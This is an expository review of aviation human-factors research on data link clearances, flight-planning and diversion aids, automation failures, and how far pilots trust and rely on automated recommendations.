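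An accident near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how serious the second kind can be. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes how the crew of a Boeing 757 accepted a clearance direct to a radio beacon called Rozo. There was nothing wrong with that goal, but they entered "R", which the flight management system matched to a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned almost all the way round while descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise, and the aircraft hit high ground.

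Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots catch such conflicts. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict, either between the goals in the clearance or in the way the automation would carry it out. The study also examined the effects of time pressure and of whether the data link display used text or graphics.

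The pilots often failed to spot the conflict, especially under time pressure, so they neither refused the change nor stepped in afterwards. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected.

The explanation lies in how pilots monitor automation. Olson reports that pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved away from scanning all the instruments in turn and instead look at particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This works quite well when the automation does too little. A pilot who expects the aircraft to start descending looks at the altitude, sees that it has not changed and knows that something is wrong. Pilots have no such check for an extra action, because they have no reason to look for something they don't expect.

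For example, changing the landing runway on the Boeing 757 and some other aircraft deletes every height restriction the crew have stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old restrictions useless. But if the controller has only moved the flight to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply. A pilot who checks that the runway is correct may still miss an altitude that the controller expects the aircraft to meet.

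Poor displays add to the problem. The flight management system shows only a small part of its data at once, so the pilot has to suspect a change and then remember which page would show it. In one simulator study, nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the right page still missed the error. Olson blames a cluttered layout full of similar-looking numbers.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation also went with poor detection. The link with trust in air traffic control makes sense, since a pilot who assumes that the controller has checked an instruction has less reason to question it. The link with low trust in the automation is odd, because distrust ought to make a pilot check more carefully.

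The rate at which pilots missed conflicts in the simulator can't be applied to ordinary flights. Every descent contained a conflict, and pilots who had noticed one or two may have started looking for more, so crews in service could well do worse. But most real clearances contain no conflict. The pattern of errors does recur in service, though. The disappearance of the departure procedure when a crew load a new route is an extra action of this kind. One pilot in the FAA-sponsored review knew that departures drop out of amended clearances, but still missed it because the departure was the same in both versions and the crew had already loaded and briefed it.

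### What pilots say they want

In *Automation management strategies*, Olson and Sarter also surveyed 206 airline pilots about whether automation should wait for their agreement (consent), act unless they stopped it (exception) or run fully automatically. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Automation had surprised 78.2 per cent of them at some point.

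Time pressure also made pilots worse at detecting conflicts in the experiment, so they prefer to let the automation go ahead in one of the conditions where they are least likely to notice a mistake. This preference makes some sense, because a pilot who has no time to check a change gains little from having to approve it, and approving a minor task may not be worth the interruption. But the survey measured what pilots would like, which is weak evidence that letting the automation go ahead under time pressure would be safer.

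The experiment is equally troubling for designers who regard consent as a safeguard, because a pilot may approve a change without understanding it, especially under time pressure.

### When the request starts in the cockpit

Crews often request a clearance change themselves rather than respond to one from the controller, and a planning aid gives them more reasons to ask. NASA's Traffic Aware Planner looks for a route or altitude change that would save time or fuel, checks it against nearby traffic and shows the result to the pilot, who decides whether to ask the controller for it.

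The gain from each request is usually small. In *An Enhanced Autonomy Approach to Automated Trajectory Negotiation*, Fernandes, Capozzi and colleagues cite a NASA evaluation in airline operations in which 65 per cent of sampled flights requested and received reroutes, saving about one minute on average. The 65 per cent is a share of flights, so it doesn't show how many requests controllers refused. Fernandes and colleagues argue that small savings add up over a flight, and estimate that on a moderately busy day, US flights might request about 1,000 reroutes that would each save more than two minutes.

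Controllers seem more likely to approve a clearance change if the pilot checks for traffic before requesting it. In one simulation that Cardosi and Lennertz review, controllers approved 68 per cent of requests the first time, and approval was most common when the cockpit had a tool for detecting conflicts with other aircraft. The equipment in such simulations worked perfectly, and Cardosi and Lennertz treat the results as a best case.

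The crew may have trouble sending the request. As of 2021, the US domestic data link let them ask for a new altitude or for a direct path to a point already on their route, but not for both in one message. Any other request produced an automatic error. A crew who wanted the aid's northern route, with its new points and return path, would have had to read it out over the radio. If the controller refuses, the reply may be no more than "unable, traffic", which gives the aid no information it can use to find an alternative. Fernandes and colleagues say that airlines limit their requests to avoid rejection.

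The proposed remedy is an automated service that would check a route against weather and forecast congestion before anyone sends it to the controller. It would give a reason if the controller was likely to refuse, and suggest an alternative built from routes that controllers had approved before. It would handle only changes starting more than 10 to 15 minutes ahead, leaving any that start sooner to the controller handling the flight.

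Asking for a change also leads a crew to expect it, and many of the misreadings in the FAA-sponsored review began with a request. If an aid has just recommended 39,000 feet and the crew have asked for it, they are less likely to notice that the reply gives 38,000. ICAO advises a controller who can't approve the requested altitude to reply UNABLE first, with a reason, and then allows the controller to offer another altitude. The older version of this guidance put the offer in a separate message, while the revision that Cardosi and Lennertz quote allows both in one message.

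Combined and separate messages can both cause problems. One crew received a single message with "unable requested altitude due to traffic" in large letters and a clearance to a different altitude in small ones, and missed the clearance. Separate messages can arrive too quickly. Another crew received one every five to ten seconds for over a minute, and the pilot assigned to check them could not keep up. Even when messages are well spaced, crews may not know which request a message answers. In the 747 survey, 52 per cent of pilots had experienced this problem at least once.

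Very small savings are a weak reason to request a clearance change. Each approved request gives the crew a new clearance to read, load and compare, so an aid that suggests five changes worth a minute each gives them five opportunities to make an error. Designers could set a minimum saving for suggestions and raise it when the crew are busy.

### Showing the crew what will change

Crews often miss small differences, so one remedy is to point them out. The US ground system began adding the words "load new route" to revised clearances because crews were not recognising them as revisions. But one pilot, used to seeing "revised", took the new wording to mean that the route had not changed. The US also adds the full route as plain text to some clearances. People involved say this seems to reduce errors, but they have no data to confirm it.

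Highlighting the differences between the old and new routes would save the crew from comparing them digit by digit. It matters a great deal, though, which versions the software compares. Suppose that the clearance round the storms also moves the landing to a parallel runway, and that the flight management system deletes height restrictions as the 757's does:

| Part of the plan | Current plan | Controller's message | Draft after loading |
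|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Through the storm line | Round the northern end | Round the northern end |
| Landing runway | 27 left | 27 right | 27 right |
| Height at the last point before the approach | 11,000 feet | Not mentioned | No restriction |

If the software compares the current plan with the message, it highlights the first two rows, which the crew already know about. It reveals the third only if it compares the current plan with the loaded draft. The display should therefore list everything that will change when the crew press "execute", including whatever the automation has added or removed by itself.

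A display like this would handle implementation conflicts better than goal conflicts. It could show that a restriction had disappeared, but if a crew accepted a climb that the aircraft could not make in time, the display would describe the plan accurately without showing that it was impossible. To show that, the aid would have to calculate the climb and display how much time the crew had to spare.

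The display should also show clearly when nothing has changed. Pilots report that they occasionally receive a "revised" clearance identical to the old one, which encourages them to assume that the next revision will also change nothing.

The controller's computers provide a second check by comparing the aircraft's route with its clearance. In North Atlantic airspace in 2020, safety analysts counted 24 cases in which crews flew, or were about to fly, their original plan instead of their clearance. Through automatic alerts or by having the crew confirm the route, controllers caught 19 of them before the aircraft left its cleared route.

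Having both pilots read each message silently requires no new equipment, but it takes time. Cardosi and Lennertz accept that crews on busy domestic routes may not be able to do this for every message, but they would insist on it for any clearance that requires the aircraft to manoeuvre.

### What silence should mean

If the crew don't reply to the proposed northern route, the controller can't tell why. The crew may not have seen the message, they may be checking the fuel, or they may have started the turn and forgotten to press WILCO. The safe rule is that without a reply, the crew have not accepted the new clearance and the old one stands. The controller still has to find out what the crew are doing, and they could avoid this by sending a prompt STANDBY.

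A proposal also needs a time limit, because the traffic and weather it is based on change. Fernandes and colleagues suggest ending an automated negotiation if it has not produced an agreement within, for example, two minutes. In Mueller and Lozito's (2008) simulation of data link clearances, crews answered nearly all the clearances within that time, including those they negotiated. Two minutes is therefore plausible for a simple change, but it is too short if the crew want to discuss the change with a dispatcher. The limit could instead depend on the proposal. If the northern route works only for an aircraft that turns within eight minutes, the display could show a latest decision time, as it would for a hold.

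When the time limit on a proposal runs out, the aid should withdraw the proposal and show that it has done so. Otherwise, a pilot who returns to the screen after a long radio call may accept a route based on a gap in the weather that has since closed.

Under the opposite rule, silence counts as agreement, and the pilot has to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this decision in air traffic control, using a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own paths and controllers would manage the exceptions. Early on, a controller may have little evidence that anything is wrong, and by the time the evidence is clear, there may be little time left to act. A pilot with 30 seconds to veto a reroute faces the same difficulty, and Olson and Sarter's results suggest that the pilot will often miss the part of the change that most needs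 a veto.

If the controller doesn't answer a crew's request to avoid a storm ahead, their current clearance still leads into it. Cardosi and Lennertz found seven reports from 2011 to 2019 of pilots who requested a weather deviation, received a refusal or no answer, and turned anyway. They were using the pilot in command's emergency authority, but in all seven cases they failed to follow the prescribed procedure, which over the North Atlantic can include moving 300 feet up or down to reduce the risk of meeting other traffic. An aid that has logged an unanswered weather request could display that procedure while the crew still have time to follow it.

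## Does a recommendation change which option pilots choose?

A crew that follows an aid's recommendation to fly north of storms might have chosen that route anyway, in which case the aid only saved them some work. Without the recommendation, they might instead have flown south or noticed a problem the aid missed. A single flight can't show what they would have done, so researchers give similar pilots the same problem with and without a recommendation and compare their choices.

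Two experiments with airline pilots, published 30 years apart, suggest that a recommendation draws pilots towards the recommended option, which helps when the option is good and does harm when it is bad. Both experiments had only eight or ten pilots in each group, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The pilots' comments as they worked are often more informative than the counts.

### Thirty pilots and four storms

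Smith and colleagues built a flight-planning program that showed weather on a map of the United States and listed the time and fuel needed for up to four routes. Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, each worked alone on four cases while thinking aloud. Each pilot used one of three versions of the program, with ten pilots per version.

In the first version, the pilot sketched a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel and arrival time. The second added a search tool that found the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and rain. The third kept both tools and also suggested a route as soon as a case began. By default, this route avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

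| Pilots out of ten | Sketching only | With search tool | With automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: worked out routes on both sides | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 2: chose the slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: worked out routes on both sides | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: worked out routes on both sides | 6 | 5 | 9 |
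| Case 4: chose the suggested northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Case 2 shows how a suggestion can help. A line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago. The southern storm looked smaller on the map, so going south looked shorter, but the two detours were nearly the same length and the southern one ran into a headwind. Four of the ten pilots who had to sketch their own routes went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. The computer always included the wind in its calculations, and all ten pilots who received its suggestion went north.

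Smith and colleagues chose case 3 because the computer would handle it badly. Storms were scattered across the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Some reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. By default, the computer suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. This route satisfied the limits because the forecast showed a gap between the storms and the computer treated the forecast as certain. But summer storms in Texas grow quickly, and the gap could easily have closed.

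A western route was better, but the computer offered it only to pilots who relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light rain. It therefore directed pilots who asked for the smoothest possible flight to an eastern route between the storms. One pilot in the sketching group chose the eastern route, compared with three who had the search tool and four who had the automatic suggestion.

That is the experiment's best-known result, but on its own it is weak evidence. If the versions made no difference, a gap at least as wide as one in ten against four in ten would still occur about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.30). The evidence that suggestions helped in case 2 is slightly stronger. Smith and colleagues report p = 0.044 for the difference between the three versions, although their test is unreliable with such small counts. An exact test comparing four with none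 gives about 0.09.

Suppose an airline installs an aid whose suggestion is poor on one flight in a hundred, and its pilots respond as they did in the experiment's two cases. Over 1,000 flights, the automatic version would avoid an eight-minute detour on four in ten of the 990 flights without a poor suggestion, saving about 3,170 minutes. On the other ten flights, it would send three more crews between two severe storms than sketching would. The airline would therefore save roughly 1,050 minutes for each extra crew sent between the storms. This estimate favors the aid, since few flights offer as tempting a mistake as case 2, and even so the time saved doesn't obviously justify the added risk.

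Case 4 had no clear right answer. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the northern detour round a storm was three minutes faster than the southern one and used about 2 per cent less fuel, but the storm was drifting north. Pilots' usual rule is to pass upwind of a thunderstorm, which here meant going south. Seven pilots with the automatic suggestion took the northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups. That difference could easily be due to chance. A third of all the pilots thought the southern detour was worth the extra fuel.

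### Why "overreliance" explains so little

The four pilots who followed the bad suggestion in case 3 relied on the computer too much, in the sense that they followed wrong advice. But Smith and colleagues object to overreliance as an explanation. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, the journal version of the work, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) point out that these pilots did not accept the suggestion blindly. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on both sides of the storms, more than in either of the other groups.

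In one session that went wrong, a pilot compared the suggested eastern route with the original plan, looked at the weather and sketched his own western route. The turbulence display showed moderate turbulence at altitudes up to 29,000 feet along the last third of his route, so he took the eastern one. Afterwards, he said he would prefer to go west.

Several others in the group did much the same. They ruled out the western route on a single criterion, thought of no other option, and returned to the computer's eastern route because it was still available. They didn't consider what would happen on that route if the forecast was wrong. The suggestion had become their default, so they didn't test it as they had tested the alternative.

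In case 1, the suggestion affected what pilots looked at. A flight from Portland towards Chicago had to pass north of a storm, and at one navigation point the pilot could stay north or begin turning back towards the destination. Pilots who sketched their own route had to zoom in and click on that point. They saw how close the earlier turn came to the storm and wondered whether the storm might move, and six of the ten chose a wider path. Most of the pilots whose computer had drawn the route looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine. Half of the automatic group never displayed the network of navigation points.

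Both paths were acceptable in case 1, so the closer look had no practical benefit there. It also delayed two of the sketching pilots, who left the original route later than they should have and burned extra fuel.

Sketching kept pilots involved in the planning, but it did not guarantee a good route in case 3, the harder case. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route had received no suggestion. He built his route a point at a time, always moving away from the nearest storm, and ended up between the two severe ones without ever comparing east with west. He too said afterwards that west was better. Another sketching pilot went all the way round the eastern side of the weather and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed.

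The explanation is based on what pilots said aloud, and a pilot may think about an uncertain forecast without mentioning it. Even so, it is more useful to a designer than "overreliance". An airline that blamed overreliance might train its pilots to consider alternatives, which nine of these ten already did. A designer who accepted Layton and colleagues' account would make the display test the suggested route in the same way as the alternative routes, including testing what happens if the storms grow.

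The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith (1997) concludes from both groups that a recommendation shown early can change how people read the situation as well as how they judge the options. A poor recommendation can strongly push them towards a poor decision. The dispatcher is supposed to be a second check on the crew, but if the same software shows both of them the same route before either has studied the weather, they may agree because the same poor recommendation influenced them both.

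Dispatchers reject many suggestions in real operations. When Alaska Airlines tried a route-planning tool called Flyways for six months from mid-2020, its dispatchers accepted 32 per cent of the tool's suggestions, according to the magazine Aerospace America. But the acceptance rate doesn't measure how well they judged the suggestions, because they could have accepted bad ones and rejected good ones.

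### Starting from the facts, or from the answer

Many airlines teach pilots to make decisions with a method called FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The dash marks a pause for the crew to reflect before they commit to a decision.

When the power cut closes Hamburg, a crew using FOR-DEC reasons forward. They start with the facts of the closure, list Hanover, Berlin, Leipzig and other possible airports, then compare the risks and benefits of each. During these three steps, they have a good chance of thinking of the other flights that will have to divert.

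A crew whose aid has already recommended Hanover can reason backward, starting with Hanover and looking for objections. The runway is long enough, the weather is acceptable and the fuel is sufficient, so they find none. These checks are sensible, but they cover only the aid's description of Hanover, which leaves out other diverting traffic. The crew would have to think about the closure itself to see the problem.

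Zhang and colleagues tested whether pilots really do reason differently when they have a recommendation. They recruited 32 professional pilots, nearly all first officers, and gave eight of them each version of a diversion aid:

- **No AI.** A table of airports with weather, runway, time and fuel, available only once an emergency began.
- **Recommendations.** The same table, sorted by the aid's score, with up to three airports marked as recommended.
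- **Continuous hints.** A table available throughout the flight, with possible problems highlighted in yellow or red but no recommended airport.
- **Both.** Hints during normal flight, then recommendations in an emergency.

Each pilot flew the same three scenarios in a simulator. In the first, an engine failed on the way from Geneva to London, and the aid recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. The researchers intended this as good advice that would build some trust in the aid. All but two of the pilots went there, including seven of the eight who had no AI.

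The second was the heart attack over the sea. Unlike the four pilots who had discussed it beforehand, 31 of the 32 in the experiment chose Casablanca, the aid's recommendation. Fourteen of them said they would normally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer and the passenger was in danger. Seven of the eight pilots without AI made the same choice, so the recommendation had no visible effect. In both scenarios, the pilots' own reasoning led them to the recommended airport.

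For the closure of Hamburg, the researchers told any pilot who asked about traffic that Hanover was running out of room. They wanted to know which pilots would think to ask.

| Pilots out of eight, after Hamburg closed | No AI | Recommendations | Continuous hints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
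| Avoided Hanover for other reasons only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Pilots given recommendations were six times as likely as those without AI to choose Hanover without considering the traffic. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio, 0.92 to 39.18, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Zhang and colleagues also report a significant one-sided exact test, with a p-value of 0.02. The two results differ because the interval relies on an approximation that works poorly with eight pilots in a group. The exact test is more reliable here, but the researchers made three such comparisons with the no-AI group, and a standard correction for this would raise the p-value to about 0.06.

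Another reason for caution is that two of the pilots without AI avoided Hanover because Berlin suited them better, and never mentioned the traffic. They chose well but showed no more foresight than the pilots who went to Hanover. Five of the eight pilots without AI thought of the traffic, compared with two of the eight with recommendations. Chance would produce a gap that wide about three times in ten, as with the storms over Texas.

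How the pilots reached their decisions supports the researchers' explanation better than the totals do. After the engine failure, all eight pilots with recommendations started from the recommended airports, while those with hints more often came up with their own. After Hamburg closed, three of the eight pilots with recommendations set the aid's list aside and thought for themselves. Only two pilots in that group considered the traffic, and both were among those three.

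The hints themselves influenced pilots, so an aid can favour an airport without recommending it. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, and the aid highlighted this in red. Pilots without AI saw the same information in plain text and dismissed it in a few words, if they mentioned it at all. Many of those who saw it in red also considered it harmless but found the colour hard to ignore, and one admitted to looking at Hanover for that reason.

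Three of the eight pilots who used the version with both hints and recommendations overlooked the traffic and went to Hanover. This version may be a good compromise, but the difference between three and six out of eight could also easily be due to chance. The experiment gives some evidence that recommendations can mislead pilots, but much less evidence that hints beforehand will protect them.

### Did the recommendation save time?

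After the engine failure, pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study chose an airport faster on average with AI than without it. The researchers timed each decision from when the pilot called up the aid, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot named an airport. Compared with pilots who had no AI, those with recommendations were 85 seconds faster on average, those with hints 99 seconds, and those with both 119 seconds. The 85-second gain fell just short of the usual standard for significance, and the differences among the three AI versions were not statistically reliable.

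In the medical emergency, pilots were 82 seconds faster with both than with recommendations alone. The paper's summary presents this as a significant gain, but the p-value was 0.073 and the interval ran from about six seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. After Hamburg closed, pilots were not in a hurry, and the version they used made no measurable difference.

Recommendations alone never clearly beat hints alone. A pilot who hasn't already thought about the options has to check a recommendation, which uses up the time it saved. Many pilots who had both hints and recommendations had already picked Casablanca during normal flight, in case something urgent happened, so they used the recommendation only to confirm their plan. Because they did some of their thinking before timing began, the measured times overstate how much hints reduce total effort, but in an emergency, the time after it begins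 is what matters.

Preparation helped less when something interrupted it. The pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine failure before they turned to the diversion. By then the aircraft had moved, and they had to look at the options again. When Hamburg closed, they had planned for emergencies that required landing quickly, but now they needed a convenient airport near Hamburg.

Both experiments presented the misleading advice late, after the aid had given good advice. This order probably made pilots more willing to accept it, but it is also realistic, because an airline would not keep an aid that was usually wrong. Having every pilot work alone was less realistic. A second pilot might have asked about the traffic at Hanover, or glanced at the recommendation and agreed.

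### Describing the problem or ordering the response

An aid can recommend an action or only show the pilot what is happening. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, a simulator study of ice building up on an aircraft during the approach to land.

Ice makes a good test because the right response depends on where the ice is. If it causes the wing to stall (stop producing enough lift), the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If it causes the tailplane to stall, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot should pull back and reduce the flap setting. A pilot who mistakes one stall for the other makes things worse, and pilots are much less familiar with tailplane stalls.

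Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches with icing. Nine had a status display, which showed the icing condition. Nine had a command display, which showed what actions to take, and nine had no aid. The researchers made the displays wrong on some approaches.

Both the status display and the command display helped pilots handle icing when the information was accurate, but pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid when it was inaccurate. Performance suffered most with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays are preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

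A likely reason is that a pilot can check a statement about the aircraft against other evidence. If the display reports ice on the wing but the nose is dropping oddly, the pilot may notice that the two don't match. An instruction to lower the nose is harder to check because the diagnosis behind it is hidden. But the status display also did harm when it was wrong, since a pilot who believes a false diagnosis can reason correctly from it and still take the wrong action.

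The icing result applies most directly to decisions made in seconds. A crew choosing between holding and diverting usually has more time to check the basis for the advice, but the storm experiment showed that pilots may not check the right information.

### Does more automation always cost more when it fails?

Icing displays and route planners may be examples of a wider pattern. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments on the degree of automation, or how much of a task the machine takes over. A higher degree improved routine performance and tended to lower workload, but people were less aware of the situation, and they did worse when the automation failed.

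Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The meta-analysis found that the costs were most likely to appear when the automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. For a planning aid, that means going from showing how much fuel each option would leave to recommending "divert".

This boundary is more useful here than a level of automation based on control or authority, as in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). In the storm experiment, all three versions left the choice entirely to the pilot, so a designer who considered only authority would treat them as equivalent. But they differed in when the computer offered a route and how much of the searching it did, and these differences were enough to change how pilots compared the options.

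In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) dispute that the pattern holds in real work. They argue that the evidence comes largely from simplified laboratory tasks, and that designers should not assume it applies to experienced staff running complicated systems. When they tested licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, the predicted trade-off did not appear.

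Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. Among other things, they objected to the kind of automation it used, its lack of a measure of routine performance, and how it assessed operators' situational awareness. They also suspected that it had too few participants to detect the effect. This last objection is hard to dismiss, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

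Jamieson and Skraaning are right, though, that expertise and setting make a difference. Professional pilots in a realistic simulator chose the same airport with and without AI in two of Zhang and colleagues' three scenarios. In the storm experiment, one suggestion improved pilots' choices and another seems to have made them worse, although the software and degree of automation were the same. The meta-analysis is a good reason to examine closely any aid that selects an action, but it can't predict how much harm a particular recommendation will do. That depends on whether the pilot already knows the answer and whether the aid lacks something the pilot would otherwise have considered.

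### Offering several options

If pilots treat a single suggestion as the default, the aid could offer more than one. Smith and colleagues propose that the computer find the best route of each kind, such as the best north of the storm and the best south of it, and let the pilot choose. The pilot would have to look at the weather to decide, and might then notice that one route depends on a doubtful forecast.

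Recommended options must differ in a way that matters to the decision. Zhang and colleagues' aid recommended up to three airports, yet six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations went to Hanover without considering the traffic. The extra airports didn't help them because the aid had left traffic out of all its scores. The aid would have been more useful if it had shown one airport close to Hamburg and one well before it, with the assumptions behind each choice.

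Smith and colleagues recognise that pilots may also fixate on the options the computer offers, and miss a better one or fail to see that all those offered are poor. They suggest a separate warning when a route passes too close to a developing problem, or a rule that stops the computer from suggesting such a route. In case 3, such a rule would have excluded the eastern route. It would also make the aid more cautious on ordinary days, when crews pass safely between storms that are further apart.

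### Holding back the advice until the pilot has chosen

Some pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study wanted to see recommendations only after they had made up their own minds. One compared this with good practice between two pilots. If the captain names a favourite airport first, the first officer will probably agree, so the captain should let the first officer speak first.

Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments outside aviation in which people followed bad advice less often when they had to decide before seeing it or wait for it to appear. However, people dislike these designs and get no help from the aid during the part of the task where they may need it most. A pilot with a sick passenger and half an hour of fuel may not have time to solve the problem alone before seeing the aid's advice.

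Pilots also risk treating the aid as a source of approval. When the aid did not recommend the airport they favoured, a few pilots in the diversion study removed or relaxed criteria they considered unimportant until it did. They then took the new ranking as confirmation. This can be a reasonable way to correct an aid whose criteria don't fit the situation, but a pilot with a bad plan could do the same. One pilot could not get the aid to recommend his choice however he changed the criteria, and this made him reconsider.

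Several pilots proposed a milder version of the same remedy, in which the pilot sets the criteria first. Before ranking the airports, the aid could then point out any criterion the pilot had forgotten. This keeps the pilot working from the facts and takes less time than a full decision. It would have accounted for the traffic at Hanover only if the pilot or the aid's designer had thought of traffic as a criterion.

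### Showing what is possible

A third approach is to display the limits and let the pilot find a solution within them. A constraint display might show which areas the aircraft has enough fuel to reach and which are blocked by terrain or weather, without marking any route as best.

In *Human-Automation Interaction for Helicopter Flight*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022) tested a constraint display with eight helicopter pilots, comparing it with an ordinary navigation display and an advisory display that suggested a single path. Each pilot met two unexpected situations with each display, for a total of 16 per display. The pilots found the best solution in 14 of the 16 situations with the constraint display, 14 with the ordinary display, and only six with the advisory display.

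The pilots still preferred the advisory display, even for unexpected situations, in which they had done worse with it than with the other displays. Designers who rely on pilots' opinions could easily choose the wrong display. It is also unclear how much the constraint display adds, since pilots did just as well in unexpected situations with a plain map. Its advantage in those situations was only that it did no harm, unlike the advisory display.

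Airline pilots have been more divided about advice. Of the 32 in the diversion study, 17 found recommendations useful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or saw no benefit. All 32 accepted hints and highlights, and 30 said the aid's greatest advantage was having so much information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. In earlier interviews, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022, *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*) showed two mock-ups of a diversion aid to pilots, who seemed to prefer unobtrusive hints to a ranked list. Given what happened with the helicopters, such preferences are only a reason to build and test a design.

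The effect of a constraint display depends on where the designer sets the limits. The red mark on Berlin's wet runway acted as a constraint, and it discouraged pilots from choosing an airport they knew to be safe. A limit can also be too generous. If a constraint display had treated the forecast over Texas as certain, it would have shown the gap between the two storms as open to a pilot looking for a way through. The display could instead shade the area each storm might cover if it grew faster than forecast, so that the gap narrows on the screen before the aircraft gets there.

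## How far should a pilot trust the aid?

A crew can't rework every recommendation from scratch, and an aid that required this would save them no work. How much checking a recommendation deserves depends on how likely it is to be wrong, but the crew seldom know this, so they have to rely on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely cited review, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability.

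Lee and See say that trust in automation can rest on three kinds of information:

- **Performance** is what the automation does, including its record so far. A pilot who has flown twenty good reroutes from the aid trusts it on this basis.
- **Process** is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. A pilot who knows that the aid treats forecasts as certain has a reason to doubt it near summer storms, even if it has never yet let the pilot down.
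- **Purpose** is why the designers built it, and whether the crew are using it for that. If an airline bought the aid to cut fuel bills, a captain may wonder how it weighs a rough ride against 200 kilograms of fuel.

Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A pilot who knows only the aid's record cannot tell whether a bad recommendation was a one-off or a sign of a general weakness, and may give up on the aid. Knowing about the forecasts lets a pilot keep using it in clear weather.

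### Matching trust to what the aid can do

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the automation's actual capability. A pilot who overtrusts an aid expects more than it can deliver, and one who distrusts it expects less than it can deliver. Lee and See add resolution, which is how far trust changes when capability changes. A pilot has poor resolution if they trust an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 99 per cent of the time, even if their average trust is roughly right.

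Specificity is whether a pilot trusts the right parts of the aid at the right times. The same aid may calculate fuel almost perfectly and predict storms badly, so a pilot with good specificity accepts its fuel figure but questions the gap it predicts between storms. The aid can also become less reliable during a flight, for instance when its weather data stop updating, and the pilot should then trust it less.

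Hiring sceptical pilots may not help airlines catch more of an aid's failures. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures in one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though they say this needs more study.

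### What pilots say and what they do

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and Lee and See warn against using one to measure the other. A pilot may trust the aid but not use it because setting it up takes too long, or distrust it but follow it because there is no time to work out an alternative. Workload and self-confidence also affect what a pilot does.

Surveys measure trust as an attitude. In *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025) asked 220 pilots how much they trusted AI to assist with pilot tasks. About 52 per cent trusted it, 29 per cent were neutral and 19 per cent did not. However, 73 per cent believed that AI could make accurate and timely decisions, so some pilots seem to think AI is capable but stop short of saying they trust it. The survey's introduction gave terrain warning systems, which pilots have used for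 decades, as an example of simple AI, and some respondents may have had those in mind. An airline can't tell from these answers whether its pilots will follow a bad recommendation to divert to a particular airport.

To find that out, someone has to observe the pilots' choices, and an acceptance rate like the one from Alaska Airlines' dispatchers is not enough. Imagine that an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are sound and 10 are wrong, to each of two pilots:

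| | Sound advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 88 | 2 | 90% |
| Pilot B | 81 | 9 | 90% |

Pilot A has excellent judgement, while Pilot B accepts nine recommendations in ten whether they are sound or wrong. Both have the same overall acceptance rate, so an airline has to count sound and wrong advice separately to tell them apart. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and the rate is 20 per cent for A and 90 per cent for B. Refusing sound advice is underreliance, and the rate is about 2 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B.

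Even separate counts don't show how much the advice influenced pilots, because some would have chosen the same plan without it. To measure this influence, researchers can give some pilots no recommendation, as the diversion experiment did, or record each pilot's own choice before showing the advice.

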